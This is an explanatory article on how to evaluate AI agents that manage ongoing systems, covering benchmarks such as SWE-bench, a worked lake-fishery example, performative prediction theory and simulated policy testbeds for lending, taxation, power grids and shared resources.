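# Evaluating AI agents that manage ongoing systems

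## How managing a system differs from finishing a task

An AI agent is an AI system that observes its surroundings, acts on them through tools, sees the result and acts again. Most agents today combine a large language model, which reads and writes text, with ordinary software, which engineers call a harness, that connects the model to a web browser, a file system or a company's database. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

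People give agents some tasks that end, such as booking a flight or fixing a bug, and someone can then check the result. But a shop, a program in daily use or a fishery needs managing for as long as it exists, and the manager's actions this month change what there is to manage next month. Researchers have good methods for testing agents on tasks that end, but those methods rest on assumptions that don't hold for ongoing work.

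### How a discrete-task test works

A discrete-task test has a starting state, an instruction, a hidden check and a pass or fail verdict. A system's state is everything about it at one moment that affects what can happen next. For a program, that includes its source files and the versions of the other software it depends on.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a widely used test of this kind, from real software projects. They started with about 90,000 changes that developers had proposed to 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept 2,294 that addressed a reported problem or request and also changed the project's tests. The agent receives the report and the project's entire code from before the change, 438,000 lines on average. It has to write a patch, a file that specifies which lines to alter. The developers' patches altered about 33 lines on average, so much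 of the difficulty is finding where to make the change.

The evaluators then apply the patch and run the project's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the developer's change and passed after it, so it checks whether the reported problem is fixed. A median of 51 further tests check that older functions still work. The agent passes only if all the tests pass. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes the test suite as hidden, so the agent cannot write code to fit the tests.

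Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* and found that task completion, usually expressed as a success rate, remained a predominant measure of performance. This measure has been useful for tracking progress. In 2023, the best model Jimenez and colleagues tested solved 1.96 percent of the problems in SWE-bench. On a later, human-vetted subset of 500 problems, Anthropic reports that scores rose from 40 percent to more than 80 percent within a year.

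The verdict deserves trust because several easily overlooked conditions hold. The work has a definite end, and competent judges agree on what success looks like; Anthropic advises engineers to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Every problem starts from a fresh copy of the code, so a bad patch to one problem cannot affect the next. The tests can immediately detect whatever the patch breaks or repairs. Nobody else edits the code while the agent works.

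### The four features of a stewardship task

A stewardship task is the job of keeping a system in good condition over time. Four features define it: no final answer completes it, the agent's actions change the conditions it will later face, some effects of those actions arrive late, and the system also changes for reasons outside the agent's control.

Most of these ideas are older than language models. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) credits the psychologist Ward Edwards with a similar list. Edwards described a series of decisions, made in real time, in which earlier choices constrain later ones and the problem changes, either by itself or because of what the decision-maker does. Firefighting, factory production and air traffic control are examples. Edwards's decisions still led towards a goal. The idea of a task without an end comes from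 reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. Researchers in that field call a task episodic if it has a terminal state and continuing if it has none. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts today's long agent tests the same way.

Managing an ongoing system, such as a shop, produces no final answer that an evaluator can mark as pass or fail. Experts will agree that a bankrupt shop did badly, but they may well disagree about one with a healthy bank balance, ageing stock and annoyed customers. The evaluator therefore has to choose what to measure and when to stop measuring, and either choice can change which agent scores highest.

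Managing a system also breaks a second assumption, that each problem is independent of the one before. In SWE-bench, a clumsy patch can lose the agent only one problem out of 2,294, but a real maintainer who accepts the same patch has to build on it next month. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents run simulated football clubs, defines management partly by this property: early decisions change the world, and the manager is then judged under the conditions those decisions created. The paper notes that mistakes rarely compound in SWE-bench and similar tests. Twelve months of management therefore can't be treated as twelve separate trials, and two agents that started in the same position may face quite different problems by the ninth month. Even the records an agent learns from are partly a result of its own actions, a problem that theorists call performative prediction.

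A check can come too early to catch an action's delayed effects. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software start-up over 500 days. Research takes days or weeks to pay off, and mistakes later drive away customers and damage the company's reputation. An agent that cuts spending on customer support has more cash the same day, so an immediate check would record a gain even if losing customers later costs more than the cut saved.

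Outside changes remove the fixed environment that makes a discrete-task test repeatable. Chen and colleagues let customers' preferences drift, the economy move in cycles and competitors raise the quality that customers expect. A price that suited the market in January may be wrong by June, even though nobody made a mistake in setting it. An agent can also look competent because demand happened to rise.

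A test may have some of these features and lack others. Wang and colleagues give the example of StockBench, a trading test that replays real market prices. The prices change constantly, but the agent's trades never move them, so the test can show how an agent copes with a changing market but not with the effects of its own trades.

### Long tasks and endless jobs

Stewardship differs from a long task because it has no end, a distinction that the common label "long-horizon" can obscure. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) contains 46 tasks that take hundreds of steps, among them reproducing scientific experiments and writing software. Its grader gives credit for partial progress, but always towards a final goal. Fan and colleagues mention another test that runs for 12 to 72 hours at a time but is still episodic, because the work is over once the agent has met the goal.

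The same caution applies to the "time horizon", one of the most quoted measures of AI progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, estimates the length of task that each model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. However long the tasks become, the measure still concerns work that a model can complete. Finishing a week's work unaided does not show that a model can keep a shop solvent for a year. Conversely, an endless job can consist of very small decisions, such as choosing one number a month.

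A test of an endless job has to stop somewhere. The test's horizon is the length of time it measures, counted here in the managed world's time, unlike METR's measure of human working time. Fan and colleagues chose 365 simulated days for their online shops, and Wang and colleagues 20 simulated years for their football clubs. These end points exist only for the test. A real shop would still have stock, debts and customers on day 366, and somebody would have to deal with the condition the agent had left them in.

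### A lake with one manager

A very small system is enough to show most of this. A lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and it starts full. Each month its one manager decides how many tonnes to catch. The fish that remain then double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. If *S* is the stock before the catch and *C* is the catch, then

next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (*S* − *C*)),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers.

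The rules come from Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, who used them to study whether several language-model agents could share a resource without exhausting it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the same lake with five agents, each of which may safely take 10 tonnes a month. With five fishers, much of the difficulty lies in reaching an agreement. A single manager has nobody to agree with, and the difficulty that remains is one of time. (In the original, the fishery also collapses if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. The one-manager lake does without that rule.)

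If the manager takes 50 tonnes from the full lake, the remaining 50 double to 100, so the manager can take 50 again every month indefinitely. Taking all 100 tonnes leaves nothing to double, and the fishery ends after one month. Fifty tonnes a month is also the most the manager can catch in the long run. A catch of 40 leaves 60 tonnes, which would double to 120, but the lake holds only 100, so 20 tonnes of growth are lost.

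The outcome at 51 is less obvious. The table gives the stock before each month's catch and the total caught by the end of that month, both in tonnes.

| Month | 50 a month: stock / total | 51 a month: stock / total | 100 at once: stock / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 51 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 102 | 0 / 100 |
| 3 | 100 / 150 | 94 / 153 | 0 / 100 |
| 4 | 100 / 200 | 86 / 204 | 0 / 100 |
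| 5 | 100 / 250 | 70 / 255 | 0 / 100 |
| 6 | 100 / 300 | 38 / 293 | 0 / 100 |
| 7 | 100 / 350 | 0 / 293 | 0 / 100 |

Catching one extra tonne a month empties the lake in the sixth month. The stock is only 2 tonnes short at first, but the shortfall roughly doubles each month because the missing fish would have bred and the manager keeps overfishing. For the first five months, the total catch is still higher than under the sustainable plan, so an evaluator who measured only the catch over that period would rank this manager above the one following the sustainable plan. An evaluator who stopped after one month would prefer the manager who emptied the lake in that month. After a year, the sustainable plan has yielded 600 tonnes, taking an extra tonne a month has yielded 293, and emptying the lake in the first month has yielded 100.

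Suppose now that a drought kills 20 tonnes of fish just before a catch, leaving 80 instead of 100. A manager who keeps taking 50 leaves 30, which double to 60. The next catch leaves 10, which double to 20, and a month later the manager takes the last of the fish. Another manager always leaves 50 tonnes in the lake and takes the rest. After the drought this manager takes 30, and the lake is full again a month later.

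Before the drought the two managers caught the same amount every month, but they had different decision rules. An agent's decision rule is what it would do in each situation, including situations that have not yet come up. (Reinforcement learning calls this a policy, which can be confusing when the managed system is a country or a city.) Each lake manager's rule fits in a sentence, but nobody has written down the decision rule of a language-model agent, so evaluators mostly learn about it by putting the agent into situations and watching what it does. Evaluators who watched the lake managers only in a year without a drought could not have learned how the managers' rules differed during one.

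### The parts of an evaluation

Such an evaluation needs a world, an agent, a score, a comparison and some repetition. The world is the set of rules for how the state changes, plus what the agent can see and do. The lake needs only one formula and one monthly number. Chen and colleagues give their agent 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. They hide the customers' true satisfaction, so the agent has to infer it from signs such as cancellations and complaints.

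A run is one complete pass through the test, from the world's starting state to the point where measurement stops. The score summarizes the run as a number, such as the total catch over 12 months. That number is hard to interpret without a comparison. A total of 293 tonnes is low, for example, when simply taking 50 tonnes a month yields 600 over the year. Evaluators therefore compare an agent with simple scripted rules as well as with other agents.

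Repetition is necessary partly because the simulated world contains random events, such as droughts. Evaluators control these with a seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random events so that runs can be repeated under the same conditions. The drought might come in month three with one seed and month ten with another, but it is the same for every manager who plays the same seed. This takes some care to arrange in a larger world, where one extra action by the agent could shift every random draw that follows. Chen and colleagues therefore give separate parts of their simulator separate random number generators, so an agent that pays for market research discovers the same new customer groups in the same order, whatever it has done elsewhere in the business.

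Two agents that start with the same seed soon face different situations, because their own decisions change the system. A language model can also respond differently to the same situation on different attempts, and sharing a seed does not remove that randomness. Piatti and colleagues removed it by turning off random sampling in the models' choice of words, then ran every simulation with five seeds. Evaluators who leave sampling on, as people usually do when they deploy agents, need several runs on the same seed to tell a better decision rule from a lucky one.

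## When a decision rule changes the data it is judged on

The easiest way to evaluate a new manager is to use existing records. If someone has run the lake for a year and recorded the stock each month, the evaluator can use those figures to calculate what the new manager would have caught. This method gives the right answer only if the stocks would have been the same under the new manager, which is not the case in a stewardship task.

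Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a program makes predictions and people act on them. A prediction or decision rule is performative if using it changes the data on which people judge it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that estimates how likely each applicant is to default. The bank charges risky applicants more interest, and the higher payments push some of them into default, so the prediction helps make itself true. A prediction can also help make itself false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers onto the fastest road that it clogs and is no longer the fastest. This can happen even when, as with the drivers, nobody is trying to manipulate the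 system.

### The distribution map

A predictive model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Training is a search for the θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction was. Ordinary theory assumes that the data come from one fixed source, so a model that did well on a large sample of past cases should do well on future ones.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a function, the distribution map D(θ). Its input is a model, and its output is the distribution of data that the world produces once that model is in use. They then define the performative risk of a model as its average loss on the data it brings about:

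PR(θ) = average of loss(*z*; θ), over cases *z* drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula because they determine both the predictions and the cases. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Stability matters because organisations commonly respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the best model to those data and deploy that one. If the current model is stable, retraining returns the same model and the cycle stops.

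### A coin that responds to its forecast

A small example from the same paper shows the difference between stable and optimal. Each coin is marked +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θ for a coin marked +1 and ½ − θ for a coin marked −1. The forecast also influences the coin, so the true chance of heads is ½ + μ + εθ for a +1 coin and ½ − μ − εθ for a −1 coin, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

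Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Before anyone publishes a forecast, a +1 coin lands heads 70% of the time, so a model trained on those data has θ = 0.20 and forecasts 70%. Once that forecast is in use, the coin lands heads 74% of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, which raises the frequency to 74.8%, and so on until both reach 75% at the stable point, θ = 0.25.

The performative risk works out as 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = ⅓.

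| Model | θ | Forecast for a +1 coin | Actual frequency of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The model with the smallest loss overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points. Its exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from 50–50, which makes the coin easier to predict.

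Suppose an analyst checks the optimal model against the data recorded while it was in use. On those data, a model with θ = 0.267 has a loss of 0.179, lower than the optimal model's 0.183, so the analyst recommends switching. The records are accurate and come from the best possible model, but after the switch the forecasts become milder, the coin moves back towards even, and the loss rises to 0.186.

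### When retraining settles down

In the coin example, each round of retraining closes four fifths of the remaining gap to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges more generally if the map is not too sensitive and the loss is sufficiently smooth and strongly convex. The map has limited sensitivity if changing the parameters by some amount changes the data by at most ε times that amount. They measure change in the data by the earth mover's distance, the least total shifting of probability that turns one distribution into the other. The loss is smooth if its slope changes at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change. It is strongly convex if it is bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least γ everywhere, which gives it a single lowest point.

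Retraining then converges to a single stable point whenever

ε < γ/β.

When the model changes, the data shift by at most ε times as much, and when the data shift, the best-fitting model changes by at most β/γ times as much. If the product εβ/γ is below one, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the model settles. The paper gives counterexamples showing that if any one of the conditions is dropped, retraining can continue forever without settling.

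In one of its examples, a model forecasts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is ½ or more, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, each with the maximum loss of 1. A constant forecast of ½ would have had a loss of 0.25.

Jumps like this occur in real institutions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, actual graduation rates jump sharply at the cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can make a large difference to a student.

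Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by choosing among several models at random. They consider algorithms that update the model after each observation, and they measure an algorithm's regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight. They prove that if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, a model picked at random from all those the algorithm has produced is stable on average. The result holds for any distribution map, including maps with jumps. In the example above, fitting each forecast to all past outcomes instead of only the last one brings the forecasts ever closer to ½.

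In that example the stable mixture is also optimal, but the theorem guarantees only stability. The "best single model with hindsight" is evaluated on data that other models generated, and is never deployed to see what data it would have produced itself.

### Retraining towards the worst outcome

Stability is an unreliable goal because a stable model can be far from optimal. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between stable and optimal models has an upper limit, which shrinks as the sensitivity does. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this limit can be as large as the whole range of models, and that the only stable model can be the one with the highest performative risk.

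The proof uses a one-line formula that can be illustrated with a shop. Each month the manager sets an advertising level *a* between 0 and 1. The public's responsiveness, *r*, depends on how visible the shop is and equals 0.75*a*. Profit is *ar* − *a*²/2, where *a*²/2 is the cost of the advertising. The manager assumes responsiveness will stay at last month's level and picks the most profitable advertising level for it, which is *a* = *r*. This cuts advertising by a quarter every month, so advertising and profit both shrink toward zero. Staying at the full level would have earned 0.25 a month, and any fixed level above zero would have earned more than the manager ends up with.

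In this example β and γ both equal 1, so the sensitivity of 0.75 is below the convergence limit, γ/β. Retraining therefore converges, as the theorem guarantees, but it converges to the worst point. Miller and colleagues find that this problem can arise when the sensitivity is between γ/2β and γ/β. When the sensitivity is below γ/2β and the distribution map meets one further condition, they prove that the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so a search can find its lowest point. They also propose using some deployments to estimate the distribution map, then choosing the model that does best on the estimate. The shop manager could have learned the effect of visibility by varying the advertising for a few months, at some cost in profit.

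### Worlds with memory

In the original theory, deploying the same model twice produces the same data, whatever happened in between. This isn't true of fishing in a lake, because a catch that a full lake replaces within a month can ruin a depleted one.

In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) add memory by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the current model and the previous distribution and returns the next distribution. A stable solution is now a model and a distribution such that the distribution stays the same while the model is in use, and the model is the best one for that distribution. They judge a model by its long-run loss, which is its loss after the distribution has settled with only that model in use.

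Memory makes it harder for retraining to converge. In one example, the data consist of a single number, and the next number is 1 + ε × (the last number) + ε × (the current forecast). Retraining sets each forecast to the last number. If ε is 0.6, each change is 20% larger than the one before, so the process never converges. Retraining converges in this example only if ε is below ½, whereas without the memory term, ε × (the last number), it would converge for any ε below 1.

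When the world takes time to settle, the evaluator also has to choose when to measure it. Brown and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants adjust their finances to suit the lender's model. They made three groups from the same 18,357 credit records: one responded to the current model, one to the model before it and one to the model before that. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest, but the gap later closed. A long-run score would miss this early unequal treatment.

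### Rules that act

A predictor deals with one case at a time, while an agent's earlier decisions affect its later ones. Reinforcement learning already allows for that, but its standard theory assumes that the probabilities of moving from one state to another are fixed, as are the rewards. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both depend on the decision rule in use. For example, recommendation software can change how its users behave, so that a later version serves users who behave differently.

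The paper's simplest example has one state and two actions. If the rule chooses action A with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − εθ for A and 0.5 + εθ for B. With ε = 0.2, B's reward is always at least as high as A's. A learner that optimises against the current rewards therefore stops choosing A and averages 0.5 per turn. Never choosing A is the stable rule, but a rule that chooses A a quarter of the time averages 0.525. Action A is like maintenance, because its own reward is slightly lower but choosing it some of the time raises the reward for B.

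Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable rule if the world doesn't react too sharply to changes in the rule and the learner's objective includes a penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions. They tested this in a small grid world, where one agent steers a figure towards a goal and others can override its moves. Retraining failed to converge when the other agents responded too abruptly or the penalty was too weak.

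*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) added memory to the same framework. In its grid world, the second agent shifts only part of the way towards its new behaviour each round. The learner can retrain every round, wait a few rounds for the environment to adjust, or wait and pool the data from all those rounds, with more weight on recent ones. Pooling converged fastest across 20 trials. All three methods aim for stable rules, so faster convergence may only mean reaching a mediocre rule sooner.

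These models attribute every change to the learner, which no shopkeeper would accept. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in each round as a mixture,

D*ₜ*(θ) = (1 − α*ₜ*) D(θ) + α*ₜ* P*ₜ*,

where P*ₜ* is an outside distribution that the model cannot affect and α*ₜ* is its share of the data. A large outside share makes the feedback less dangerous. If at least half the data come from outside in every round, retraining tolerates a sensitivity twice as high as before. But the stable point now moves as the outside world changes, and a model trained on last month's data is always chasing it. Lee and Zrnic show that the extra loss grows with the total distance the stable point travels. Slow drift therefore costs little, and rapid swings can make retraining useless.

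An evaluator with only one history usually cannot tell whether a change came from the agent's decision or from outside events. If sales fall after a price rise, the cause may be the price, the economy, or both. To separate them, the evaluator needs a second history with the same outside events but a different decision. A simulator can produce one by reusing the random seed.

### Each rule in its own lake

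An evaluator can check whether a rule is stable with one deployment, by collecting the data that result and looking for an alternative that does better on them. Checking whether the rule is optimal takes far more, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, because the evaluator has to judge each alternative on the data that alternative would produce.

Suppose the only records of the lake from the previous section come from the manager who took 50 tonnes a month, so every recorded month begins with 100 tonnes of fish. An evaluator wants to use them to score rules that take a fixed share of the stock. Judged on these records, a rule that takes 60% appears to catch 60 tonnes in each of the 12 months, or 720 tonnes in total, compared with the 600 the manager caught.

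In its own lake, the same rule takes 60 tonnes in the first month and leaves 40, which double to 80. The next month it takes 48 and leaves 32, which double to 64. The stock shrinks by a fifth every month, and the year's catch is about 279 tonnes.

| Share of stock taken each month | Year's catch scored on the records (tonnes) | Year's catch in its own lake (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 480 | 480 |
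| 50% | 600 | 600 |
| 60% | 720 | 279 |
| 80% | 960 | 133 |
| 100% | 1,200 | 100 |

The two columns agree up to 50%, because those rules leave enough fish to refill the lake, as the recorded manager did. Above 50%, the ranking based on the records is the reverse of the correct one.

Collecting fresh records from each new rule does not help if the evaluator keeps scoring the same way. In any month that begins with fish in the lake, taking all of them gives the highest score, so 100% is the only share that passes the stability check. That rule destroys the fishery. Its records show a catch of 100 tonnes in the first month and an empty lake for the rest of the year, but no other share scores better on those records.

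The scoring fails because it treats each month's stock as given. An evaluator who knew how the fish breed could work out the real consequences, but the records can't supply that knowledge because no month in them began with 80 tonnes, or 64. Methods that learn decision rules from recorded data have the same limit. Mandal and colleagues have to assume overlap, meaning that the data cover the situations the best new rule would lead to and the actions it would take in them. Records from a well-run lake overlap poorly with bad rules because they never show what happens when stocks run low.

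Earlier methods in performative reinforcement learning aimed only at stable rules. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably reaches an optimal rule in a reasonable number of steps. The method shifts the current rule slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, evaluates each version in the environment it creates, and compares the total rewards. Repeating this in many directions shows how to change the rule to increase the total reward.

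The number of evaluations needed grows roughly with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many. That is feasible in a simulator, but not in a business where each evaluation takes a year. The proof also assumes that every rule visits every state reasonably often. This assumption fails if the lake always starts full, because a manager who leaves 50 tonnes each month never sees a depleted lake. Starting runs from many different stock levels would fix this.

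Most evaluators want to find the best of a few agents, perhaps five, rather than the best possible rule. To do this, they need to run each agent in its own copy of the world, with enough repetitions to account for luck. Likewise, a fair test of an agent that maintains software includes work on code that its own earlier patches have changed.

### How far the theory reaches

Almost nobody knows the distribution map of a real system, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records one. Collecting such data would mean deploying many models on real people and recording what each one caused, which would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and would still cover only the models tried. Researchers instead invent a map, or take real data such as loan records and add a formula for how applicants respond. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify that a fixed transition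 map exists in practice, let alone to measure how sensitive it is. They advise reading their guarantees as conditional, meaning that retraining is sensible if the world responds only weakly to changes in the model. A company therefore can't use a threshold such as γ/β to certify a real deployment. Simulators that stand in for the unknown map make the comparison possible, but the results depend on how closely the simulator matches the real system.

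Language-model agents raise a further doubt, because most of the convergence theorems compare models whose parameters differ slightly and assume that the resulting data differ slightly too. People usually change such an agent by rewriting its instructions or swapping the underlying model, and one added sentence might alter a year of decisions. The theory is also least developed for agents that act. Mandal and colleagues prove results for worlds small enough to list every state and action in a table. They leave open larger worlds, where a learner has to generalise from one state to another, as neural networks do, and they warn that a stable rule might not exist there. Farina and Perdomo do not need the map to be smooth, but they still need a learning algorithm with low regret, and they obtain only a stable mixture.

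This objection weakens the guarantees about retraining much more than the case against scoring agents on old records. The lake's long-run behaviour is far from smooth, since one extra tonne a month is enough to empty it. If small changes to an agent can have such large effects, the records of one version are an even poorer guide to the next.

The theory was developed for prediction, so it uses accuracy as the measure of success, and this creates another problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them. When the help works, the student graduates and the prediction turns out wrong, which increases performative risk. By the same measure, a model could score well if schools abandoned the students it predicted would fail, much as the optimal coin forecast scores well by making the coin more lopsided. The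 reinforcement-learning versions avoid this by replacing accuracy with a reward, such as tonnes of fish caught, but someone still has to choose the reward.

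## Policy testbeds: trying rules on a simulated society

A policy testbed is a simulated world in which researchers apply a rule to a model of people or resources and measure how it responds over many rounds. A government could use one to compare ten tax systems, which it could not do by imposing each of them on the same real country. The simulator takes the place of the distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that someone who knows the map well enough to simulate it can retrain a model as often as necessary without affecting the real world. Nobody knows a society that well, so the builder of a testbed has to guess how people respond, and that guess can determine which rule performs best.

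### What a testbed has to contain

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) presents a Google software kit for building such simulations. In each round, a decision-maker sees part of the state, such as an applicant's credit score, and acts on it, perhaps by granting a loan. The simulator determines the outcome, such as a default, and updates the state for the next round. The measures of success use the whole history.

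Long-run effects appear only if something carries over between rounds, such as a credit score, savings or a stock of fish. The rule must also keep acting on the conditions it has created. The simulated people need a way to change their behavior and enough time to do so. Measurement has to continue until the slow effects appear, and it should track groups separately, because an average can rise while one group loses.

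In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how the time simulated workers have to respond to a tax affects welfare. A planner program sets the workers' tax rates and revises them once per tax year. With a tax year of 8 steps, the planner reached 62% of the best attainable welfare. With 128 steps it reached 90%, and doubling the year to 256 steps added nothing. The workers needed about 120 steps to finish adjusting, so in the shorter years the planner evaluated each tax using behaviour carried over from the previous one.

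### Lending rules and their delayed effects

Early testbeds of this kind came from research on fairness in machine learning, where researchers usually checked a rule on one snapshot of data. For example, a bank that wants to protect a disadvantaged group can adopt a rule such as demographic parity, which requires it to lend to the same share of each group, or equality of opportunity, which requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how these rules affect borrowers' credit scores afterwards.

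In the simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after defaulting. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank needs a repayment chance above 80% to make money.

Suppose a group has three applicants, with repayment chances of 90%, 70% and 30%. Lending to only the first raises the group's average score by 17.5 points, and lending to the first two raises it by 20. Lending to all three lowers it by 7.5. A bank that only wants profit lends to just the first applicant. A rule that requires the bank to match its lending rate for a better-off group can lead it to lend to all three.

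Liu and colleagues found this effect when they applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity led the bank to lend to so many black applicants that the group's average score fell, while equality of opportunity did about as well for the group as profit-seeking. When the researchers made a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank became so cautious that demographic parity no longer did harm.

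This model covers a single round of loans. Srinivasan reports what happened when Google researchers let the rounds continue, so that each repayment or default changed the scores on which the bank judged later applications. Equality of opportunity now widened the gap in credit scores between the groups, compared with a profit-seeking bank, because the bank lent to riskier members of the disadvantaged group. The same group also received many more loans. Someone who counts loans will call the rule a success, and someone who counts credit scores will call it a failure. (The simulated world was a deliberately simple one, so the longer run may not be the only reason why the verdict differs from that of Liu and colleagues.)

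A bank can also satisfy the fairness measure in every year but not over the long run. Suppose it lends to 50% of the creditworthy applicants in each group in the first year, and to 90% in the second. If one group had 100 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, and the other had 300 and then 100, the bank has lent to 80% of the first group's creditworthy applicants over the two years and 60% of the second's.

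Demographic parity can look better under other assumptions about how a population changes. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) also used credit scores separated by race, but modeled the effect of current loans on future applicants differently. In that model, demographic parity temporarily harmed the advantaged group, then left both groups better off than before.

### Workers who respond to taxes

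The borrowers in these models make no choices; they repay with a probability that depends on their score. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated workers who learn to maximise their own well-being after tax. In their main simulated world, four or ten workers move around a map, gather materials, trade them and build houses for income. Work takes effort, and more skilled workers earn more for the same effort. A planner learns to set tax rates that maximise a measure of social welfare. It sets the rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the workers receive equal shares of the revenue.

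Training the workers and the planner at once is unstable, because each tax change alters what workers do, and that in turn alters which taxes work. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the learning, introducing the costs of work gradually and taxes after that. They also exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise, so that the workers could respond sensibly to many different tax systems.

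The baseline was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. The formula assumes that everyone decides once. In a simulated economy where that was true, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates as the formula, which is good evidence that the learning method works. In one version of the larger world, with four workers, the planner's taxes scored 8% higher than the formula's on a welfare measure that favours people with low incomes, and 12% higher on equality multiplied by productivity. This was despite the workers having learned ways to lower their tax bills.

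Zheng and colleagues argue that their approach escapes the Lucas critique, the economists' version of the objection to judging a new rule on old records, and this is true for the behaviour the simulator includes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the tax systems depends on the chosen welfare measure and on nobody responding in ways the simulator leaves out. The simulated workers can only move, gather, trade and build, so they cannot emigrate or hide income. Zheng and colleagues modelled only rational workers, and they warn readers not to apply the results to any real economy.

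### Keeping a power network running

A testbed avoids most of these doubts if physics determines the response. "Learning to Run a Power Network", or L2RPN, was a yearly competition from 2019 to 2023, and researchers still use its simulator. The agent manages an electricity grid while supply and demand change. It can switch lines on and off and rearrange the connections inside substations, and it must prevent one overload from setting off a chain of failures. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first competition, in which agents ran a grid for several days in five-minute steps. The grid had 20 power lines that year and 59 the next, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

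In 2019, the organisers scored agents on spare capacity on the lines. The later score combines operating costs, energy losses and the cost of a blackout, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports that in the 2022 competition, an agent that does nothing scores 0, an agent that keeps the grid running through every test scores 80, and only one that also keeps losses and costs low can reach 100. An agent that does worse than one that does nothing can score as low as −100.

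With no intervention, the grid ran for a median of 229 time steps. A simple greedy rule lasted 1,014 steps and scored 38. TopoAgent, an agent from earlier work that the researchers used for comparison, lasted 1,232 steps and scored 41. Both scores were about half the 80 points given for finishing. Much of the skill was in knowing when not to act. According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), successful agents since the first year of the series have left the grid alone until the load on a line passes a warning level.

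### GovSim and the shared lake

The lake in the earlier sections comes from GovSim, a testbed in which language models play people who share a resource. Piatti and colleagues wrote three scenarios with the same arithmetic. In the first, five fishers share the lake. In the second, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, each sheep eats one hectare a month, and the remaining grass doubles. In the third, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water. Every month the agents choose in private how much to take, see what everyone took, and then talk. A run lasts 12 months unless the resource collapses first.

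Piatti and colleagues measure how many months the resource survives and what share of runs reach the twelfth month. They also measure the total harvest as a percentage of the most the group could have taken sustainably (efficiency), how equally the agents shared the harvest, and how often they took too much.

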